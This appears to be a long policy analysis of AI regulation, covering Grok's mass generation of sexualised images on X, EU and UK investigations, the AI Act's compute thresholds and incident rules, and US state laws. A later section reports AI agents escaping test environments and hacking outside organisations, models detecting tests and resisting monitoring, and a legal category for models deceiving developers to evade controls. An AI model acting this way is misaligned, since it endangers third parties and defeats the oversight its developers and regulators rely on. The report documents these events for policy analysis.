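X introduced a one-click feature for editing images with Grok on December 29, 2025. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an investigation for *The New York Times*, that Grok's output rose from about 312,000 images in the nine days before that post to over 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31.

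The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, separately estimated how many of the images were sexual. CCDH published its results in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026).

| | *The New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 |
| Images from Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
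| Images examined | 525,000 from January 1 to 7 | A random 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million, including 23,000 of children |

The *Times* used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH, which also used AI, found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, including 101 of people who were probably children, according to a table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then scaled up both counts in proportion to the 4.6 million total.

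With a random sample of 20,000, chance alone would move the 3 million figure by only about 30,000 in either direction. The figure for children depends on just 101 pictures, so chance could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. Mistakes about people's ages could widen that range.

CCDH's definition of a sexualised picture matters more than its arithmetic. It counted any picture that showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. The definition does not depend on consent, so Musk's own bikini picture would count, and the 3 million pictures probably include some that harmed nobody. But even a small fraction of the total would mean many victims. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake pornography of real people, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

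On January 8, X limited Grok's image generation on its network to some paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On January 14, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither change applied to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual pictures in private.

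Removing the existing pictures also took time. Of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample, 29 were still publicly accessible on X on January 15, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

Outside testers kept finding faults for months. *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Grok could still produce fake nudes in June. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026). (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) These tests show that the safeguards could fail, but not how often ordinary users got such pictures.

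Researchers could estimate the scale in January only because Grok had posted its pictures in public, where an analytics company could collect them. Nobody outside the business can do a similar count for Grok's app and website. X's restrictions may have moved some activity there, in which case the public numbers would exaggerate the improvement.

The business had no such difficulty, so a lack of information can't explain the delay. It had a commercial reason to leave the feature on. On January 6, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history, without mentioning the images. The business may also have had too few people to respond. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by *The Washington Post*.

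### Three risk reports without Grok

The Digital Services Act already required X, as a designated service, to look for this kind of danger in its yearly risk assessments. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes a forthcoming study of the three yearly reports X has produced, none of which mentioned Grok as a potential risk.

The Act covers a service and its "related systems", a phrase that also affects how much of ChatGPT the Commission can oversee. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok was either part of X or a related system. Either way, X should have assessed it.

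A company that assesses itself also chooses what to assess, and leaving a product out can hide more than describing it badly. The reports left Grok out, so there was no claim to check. If X had written that Grok's image tools were low-risk, a reader could have asked for the tests behind that claim. An outside auditor can notice an omission, but only by comparing the report with the product instead of checking the report's claims.

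A company has to leave some features out of its report, since a large network has hundreds and a report on all of them would be unreadable. Vergnolle wants the Commission to set clear limits on what a company may omit. The account that posted the January pictures is an easy case because its posts were content on X. Grok's separate app is a harder case because it uses the same technology and belongs to the same business, but a picture made there reaches X only if someone posts it.

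X did assess child sexual abuse material in general. One report called it a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that X's controls were managing the risk, and classed its spread as a "low risk item". That rating is reliable only if the controls work. Vergnolle also found that the reports treated protecting minors mainly as a matter of checking ages and keeping children away from adult content, but age checks don't protect a child whose photograph is uploaded by an adult.

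### The European Commission's investigation

On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. Those risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also extended its December 2023 investigation into the systems that recommend posts on X.

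The Act requires an assessment before any launch with a critical effect on risk, as well as an annual report. The pre-launch requirement matters here because X could argue that no annual report can assess a feature that launches after it. As part of the new case, the Commission is investigating whether X carried out a pre-launch assessment for Grok's functions and submitted the report in time.

This may be the simplest part to prove, because the Commission knows whether it received a report before the launch. In most cases about risk assessments, it has to show that a long document is inadequate. For example, it called Meta's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary", according to CCDH's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026). X's remaining defence would be that the change was not critical, which is difficult to maintain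 after 3 million sexualised pictures. A fair judgement would also have to consider what X could have foreseen in December, which was a good deal, since apps for undressing people in photographs were already notorious.

The case was still open on December 3, when Vergnolle's article appeared. If the Commission believes X broke the rules, it must issue preliminary findings. X could then read the investigation file and reply in writing, and the Commission would consult the board of national regulators before making a final decision.

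These steps can take years. On the same day, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in a case it had opened in April 2024. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the risk had remained largely unchanged through four of Meta's yearly reports. At the pace of the Meta case, preliminary findings on Grok would arrive around September 2028. At the pace of the Temu case, which went from opening to fine in 19 months, a decision on Grok would arrive around August 2027.

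X sometimes changes its practices under pressure from the Commission. In July 2026, in a case separate from the Grok investigation, the Commission accepted measures that X had proposed to correct the infringements behind its €120 million fine, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X made its main changes to Grok within three weeks of launching the feature, before the Commission had opened its investigation. Public anger and inquiries in several other countries probably influenced those changes more than the prospect of a European fine.

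### What Ofcom could and could not investigate

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened an investigation a week later. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

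The Act gave Ofcom less power over Grok than over X. In a statement on February 3, Ofcom (2026) explained that a chatbot falls entirely outside the Act if it does not let users interact with one another, does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it generally covers an image made without an internet search only if users can share the image with one another through the service or if the image is pornographic. In the second case, the main requirement is to check users' ages.

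Ofcom therefore said that it could not investigate the standalone version of Grok for creating illegal images. If a man used Grok's app to make a fake nude of a former colleague, for example, Ofcom could not ask why the app had made it. It could ask whether the app had checked that he was an adult and, if he posted the image on X, whether X had done enough to stop it from spreading.

The gap probably exists because lawmakers were thinking of social networks, so they wrote the law to cover harmful material that passes between users. A chatbot can produce such material for one person with no other user involved.

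Other British law covered some of what the Online Safety Act missed. Since February 6 it has been a crime to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one, so the man could be prosecuted even if he never shared the picture. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is also investigating whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok, and whether they had suitable safeguards against harmful images. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data, so the office can examine the creation of the picture as well as its spread.

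Ofcom also told companies in September that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom (2026) said these measures were meant to stop such images from spreading on platforms. They would help a woman whose picture is circulating on a social network, but they don't address a chatbot that makes pictures in private.

To find out what X was doing, Ofcom sent it legally binding demands for information, with fines for incomplete or inaccurate answers. Ofcom also ran what it called a behavioural audit of X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation.

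Ofcom's audit was closer to product testing than to a financial audit. Regulators who use their own accounts can see what a service shows an adult, a child or someone who hasn't verified their age, without reading real people's messages or relying on the company's description of its safeguards. But such an audit cannot measure how often real users produce illegal images. Ofcom had also announced the audit publicly, so X had some chance to behave better than usual during the test.

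The public has learned little from either method. Ofcom refused a freedom of information request for X's response to its enquiries, because a statute bars it from disclosing what it learns about a business through its regulatory work unless the business consents or a legal exception applies. Companies might be less candid with a regulator that published everything, though X was legally required to answer Ofcom's enquiries.

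On October 14 Ofcom narrowed its investigation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that some users could see pornography on X without proving they were adults. The fault appeared only under specific conditions and had no direct connection to the reports about Grok. X fixed it immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the question of whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful material, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content.

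The duties that Ofcom set aside mainly protect children from what they might see. Sexual images of children are illegal content, so they remain in the investigation, as do non-consensual intimate images of adults. Setting those duties aside could speed up the case by removing a question that has little to do with Grok. Nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom was still considering whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken the law. It planned another update before the end of the year.

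Negotiation had produced quicker results on a different problem. In May X promised to review reports of suspected terrorist and hate content faster and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year. In October X's first performance report showed that it had met the agreed speed targets, though Ofcom remained concerned about how X handled such content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A promise like this gives the regulator regular figures without having to find the company guilty. But a company can meet a speed target while making poor decisions about the reports it reviews.

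### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU has since amended the AI Act to make it illegal to supply AI systems that create such images without adequate safeguards. The ban on "nudification" took effect on December 2, 2026. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, led the work on it, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

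The EU ban covers realistic pictures, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depict that person in a sexual act, without their explicit consent. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ban applies to selling, putting into service and using AI systems that generate such material. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

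The ban also applies to systems made for other purposes. As Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, a provider may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, which could include detecting abuse. A general image tool such as Grok therefore has to meet the same requirement as an app marketed for undressing people. The ban also covers Grok's own app and website, which Ofcom could not investigate for creating illegal images.

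What counts as adequate is still unsettled. No filter catches everything, so it would be unreasonable to make a system illegal over a single failure, but a token filter shouldn't be enough to comply. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

A ban on showing intimate parts or explicit activity may also miss much of what Grok produced in January. CCDH counted people in swimwear as sexualised, but a picture of a woman in a bikini may show neither intimate parts nor explicit activity. The Digital Services Act is broader because it requires designated services to consider gender-based violence and harm to well-being even when an individual picture is lawful.

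NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. The finding comes from research by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU.

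One day is too short to test enforcement, but the companies had known the date in advance, and most of them evidently did not expect trouble. The Commission had sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they were preventing the spread of these tools. Regulators can reach those companies more easily than an anonymous website. In Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, the office coordinating enforcement of the AI Act was only five months old.

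Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not vigorously enforced its existing ones. This criticism is strong in the case of Grok on X, because the Digital Services Act already required X to assess the danger before launch, and the new ban will not punish anyone for what happened in January. Adding rules without finishing existing cases also gives companies more to document but not much more reason to comply.

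The criticism is weaker for the nudification sites. None is a very large social network with a yearly risk report, and enforcing X's duties would not affect them. The same is true of the separate Grok app if the Commission decides it isn't a related system. For those products, the ban adds a duty for the company that supplies the tool. Both laws depend on officials with the time and political backing to enforce them.

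### American pressure and the free-speech objection

The political backing is uncertain because X is an American company and the US government opposes much of Europe's platform law. Vergnolle reports intense pressure from Washington, including the visa bans on EU officials, to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act.

People who study the platforms have also come under pressure. Secretary of State Marco Rubio sanctioned Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive. Klasfeld (2026), in *Saturday Rewind*, attributes this to an earlier CCDH study of hate speech on X. Musk had sued the group over its data collection for that study. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. CCDH published its estimates of Grok's output anyway, but a smaller group might decide the risk is too great. Regulators would then have less independent evidence for checking a company's own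 account.

It is hard to tell how much the pressure has affected the Commission. A slow investigation into Grok proves little, because the Meta case was slow too. The Commission has also continued to act against American companies, as with its findings against Meta on December 3. If it settled the Grok case for much less than it demanded of Temu, a Chinese company, the suspicion that it had yielded to pressure would be easier to justify.

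American officials argue that European platform rules amount to censorship. As with Canada's bill, heavy fines over a loosely defined risk could lead companies to remove lawful posts to be safe. This is a reasonable concern about political speech, where people disagree about what is harmful and the official who decides may have a stake in the decision.

It is much weaker against rules on fake nudes of real people. Few people defend a right to make them without consent, and sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere. The United States itself restricts such images through the TAKE IT DOWN Act. California opened an inquiry into the same images soon after Ofcom did, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. A strict filter would probably block some borderline cases, such as a satirical picture of a politician in a swimsuit.

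The choice of remedy also affects how much speech is at risk. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms or advertisers withdraw from a service, or to make internet providers block it. Blocking X would stop millions of people who had never asked Grok for a picture from posting there. Ofcom says that the law sets a high bar for such orders and that it is unlikely to seek them routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression. Requiring X to stop Grok from undressing real people in images, roughly what X had already promised in January, would leave users free to post their opinions.

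Vergnolle fears that if the Commission cannot enforce the Act against child sexual abuse material, it has little hope of enforcing it against disinformation or addictive design. That seems right about the Commission's capacity. But a successful case against X would not answer the free-speech objection to policing disinformation, because almost nobody defends the kind of content at issue in that case.

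## The European AI Office and the most capable models

The Digital Services Act, which the Commission is using against X, regulates services. The EU's AI Act also regulates the models those services run on. A developer has the same duties for its model whether people use it through the developer's own chatbot, a cloud company or a photo app made by two people. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

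Every developer of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the model's training content, and document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties.

### Which models count

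The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread through products that others build on the model.

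That definition is hard to apply to a model still in training, so Article 51 adds a simpler test. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). An operation is a single addition or multiplication.

Developers split training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training software works out how to correct it. This gives a rough formula:

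training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, the result is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵,

or more than three times the threshold. These numbers are close to the ones Meta published in 2024 for its largest Llama 3.1 model. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same text would need 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below the threshold. The formula covers only pretraining, but the Commission's guidelines also count later stages of training and the computing that a developer uses to generate artificial training data.

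A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results and how many businesses use it. The image model behind the invented photo app would probably be too small for the presumption to apply, so the strictest duties would do little to protect the woman in the photograph.

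### Does computing power still track danger?

A company can calculate the number of operations needed to train a model before it has a finished model to test, and for years more computing power fairly reliably produced more capable models. But developers can also improve a model with more efficient algorithms, as Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes. A fixed threshold for training operations does not adjust for these improvements.

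In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

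These figures don't show that Claude models fall outside the EU's presumption, because the EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations rather than 10²⁶. Models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁵ operations would both fit Kaplan's description, but only the second would exceed the EU's threshold.

The 10²⁵ threshold is probably going out of date quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study that puts many AI tests on a single scale, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that rate had held since the Act came into force in August 2024, a developer in August 2026 could have matched an older 10²⁵ model with about 2.8 × 10²³ operations (10²⁵ ÷ 36). The Commission uses 10²³ as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all. But the sixfold figure is an average, and progress on a particular dangerous skill could be faster or slower.

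How much this matters depends on the danger. A model that can help someone make a dangerous virus is harmful however capable other models are, so as training such a model takes less computation, the threshold will miss more of them. The danger from cyberattacks may depend more on whether a model is ahead of defenders' tools. In that case the threshold can cover too many models, because a 2024 model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations stays above it after many others have overtaken it.

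The obvious replacements also have problems. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. As Kaplan points out, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A company could stay within a limit on loss and still make its model much more capable. Tests of what a model can do are more direct, but they come later, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

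Computing power still seems useful as a first filter, provided the Commission uses its powers to change the threshold and designate models below it. Kaplan himself calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

A more practical difficulty is that outsiders can't count the operations. If the public estimates for Claude were usually wrong, the AI Office can rely on little except the developer's word unless it demands the records. In November, three civil-society groups complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

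### From the Act's duties to the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by attacking it to find faults, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. The article doesn't specify which tests are enough or how many days the developer has to report an incident.

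The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer first writes a framework that sets out the levels of risk it would accept. It then tests whether each model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, escape human control, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate people on a large scale. If the developer judges the remaining risk acceptable, it can release the model and must explain that judgment in a report to the AI Office.

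Developers still set their own thresholds, as they do under self-regulation, but they now have to defend them to an authority that can demand the evidence. The public gains less, because the Code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only when necessary to deal with the risk.

The Code also requires monitoring after release. Its examples include collecting user feedback, offering rewards for reports of faults, watching public forums for patterns of misuse and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Because these are only examples, a developer might comply without having staff read any conversations. The Code sets no threshold for calling the police.

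Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model before release, unless it is similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe, or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, the developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, and in some cases to a version with fewer safeguards. The exception for a failed search could become a large loophole while qualified evaluators are scarce. The AI Office has begun to work out who would qualify, in a workshop described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

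For serious incidents, the Code replaces "undue delay" with deadlines that start when the developer learns of its model's involvement.

| What the model helped to cause | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

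The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge happened in the EU, OpenAI would probably have to report it within ten days of finding good reason to suspect that ChatGPT had contributed. But the deadlines would not have applied when OpenAI banned the account eight months earlier, because nobody had yet been hurt. The deadlines also give a developer a reason not to investigate its own model's involvement too closely, which makes the monitoring duty more important.

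Companies can choose whether to sign the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

Meta had a point about outside evaluators, since Article 55 requires evaluation without requiring outsiders to do it. But a code that merely repeated the Act would have been useless as guidance. A company that refuses to sign still has the underlying duties and has to show the AI Office that it meets them in some other way.

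### What 76 experts thought in 2024

While the Code was being drafted, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts which safety measures would work. They took 37 measures from earlier publications and cut the list to 27 after 15 workshop participants rated them. The experts judged whether each measure would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; and harmful bias. They could also say that a measure was not technically feasible.

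Experts rated reports and checks by outsiders favorably. Each range below shows the lowest and highest levels of expert agreement, across the different risks, that a measure would be effective.

| Measure | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
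| Outside assessment of how the company tests | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Limits set by a third party that would halt development or release | 51–78% |
| Filtering dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% |

At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. Such broad approval makes the survey less useful for choosing between measures. But the experts also picked their preferred combinations, and incident reports, independent audits and risk assessments were again the most popular.

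The experts gave these opinions in 2024, before the AI Act's rules on models applied to anyone. About 80% of them worked in universities or non-profits and only 7.9%, or six people, in industry, so the survey is weak evidence of what developers thought. People who worry about systemic risks may also have been more willing to answer. The lead researcher works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation.

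The survey also asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. An expert could agree that incident reports would be effective under those conditions and still expect an understaffed office to leave them unread.

### Powers and staff

The AI Office can demand documents and information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

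Model access may be the most valuable of these powers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the EU had waited months for access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with dangerous cyberattack abilities. The AI Office can now demand access and fine a company for refusing, even if the model turns out to be safe. The power to recall a model is less useful when the model is open-weight and people have already downloaded it.

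The European Commission says its first choice is to hold private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, keeping its formal powers in reserve. A dialogue can fix a problem faster than a legal case, and a small office could not open a case against every developer. But because the dialogues are private, the public can't tell whether they made a model safer or only persuaded the regulator to wait longer.

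The office is small for its job. In June 2026 the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In July, The Next Web put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office at the time. But the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised continuing criticism of the pace and funding of enforcement.

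A scientific panel of 60 independent experts makes up for some of the shortage. By simple majority, the panel can formally alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk, including one below the computing threshold. A third of its members can also ask the office to request information from a developer, though the office may refuse, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. These powers are a useful safeguard if the office grows too close to the companies it supervises. However, panel members serve in a personal capacity and can't replace full-time inspectors.

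The AI Office has also opened confidential channels for complainants, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. The two-person photo company could use the last channel to report that its supplier was withholding information. The woman in the photograph would normally have to take a complaint about the app itself to a national authority, because the AI Office supervises an AI product mainly when the company behind it also made the underlying model, or when the product is part of a service designated under the Digital Services Act.

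Amendments to the AI Act that took effect on July 27, 2026 left the office's powers over general-purpose models in place. They mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Those rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amendments also added the ban on nudification tools and gave the AI Office responsibility for AI systems inside designated services.

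### AI agents that escaped from tests

The Office gained these powers just after two incidents that made them look necessary. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself, had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then announced that its models had broken into the systems of three other organisations during tests. No customer had asked for these attacks, so monitoring customers' accounts would not have caught them.

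OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to reporting linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by July 31, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, had found the office very cooperative before August and thought the requests showed that it now expected companies to be ready. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen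 didn't name the recipients but said the Commission had skipped some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

In October Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Constantin (2026) adds in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one security question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. So a public authority has asked developers how they watch for misuse and can fine them for a false answer, though the answers remain confidential.

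OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the hacks. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. The scientific panel helped write the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what they had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

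The AI Office has been more forceful in public than in its formal decisions. In September a Commission spokesman said that developers should "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December the Commission had still only asked questions. According to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January.

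Any investigation will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers the hacks, since both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". That phrase seems to refer to planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its agent inside, even though Hugging Face's real servers became involved. The Commission would have a stronger case if the models in the tests were already on sale, because the developers would then clearly have had continuing duties to assess and reduce the models' risks. For a model that no customer has ever used, the lawyers' reading seems more natural.

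That reading would leave a large gap. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 notes that the November model scored well above Anthropic's best public one. A company's own staff and test systems may use such a model for months before customers do. If the exemption covers that whole period, the AI Office could fine a developer for a poor risk assessment of an older, released model but not for letting a more dangerous one out of its laboratory.

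## The United States: incident reports, access before release and subpoenas

Congress has passed no general law on AI. States have filled part of the gap with disclosure rules, while federal officials have stretched powers that Congress gave them for other purposes. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services what they have found about catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, including unreleased ones, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

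### What California and New York require

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers replaced much of its original text with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, so both laws cover the same "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

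The computing threshold is ten times the EU's and may already be too high. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are below it, so they appear to fall outside both laws. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of its larger models, but it would not have to report to either state on the smaller ones.

A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and review it every year. The framework also covers independent assessments, security for unreleased model weights and plans for responding to incidents, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and risk assessment results. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California and New York require identical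 frameworks and reports.

These laws still let companies write their own safety standards, but ban them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. That ban is the main advance on the 2023 White House commitments, which carried no penalty. The penalties are small, though: California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York's attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives amounts ten times as high for the original bill.

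California also protects whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered a danger might have to rely on the state's general employment law. New York's law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. Large developers will share the office's costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

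### Which incidents companies must report

Both laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", a term that covers four situations:

- somebody steals or tampers with model weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

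A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. California allows 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. New York allows 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, says a report under the New York law consists of the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

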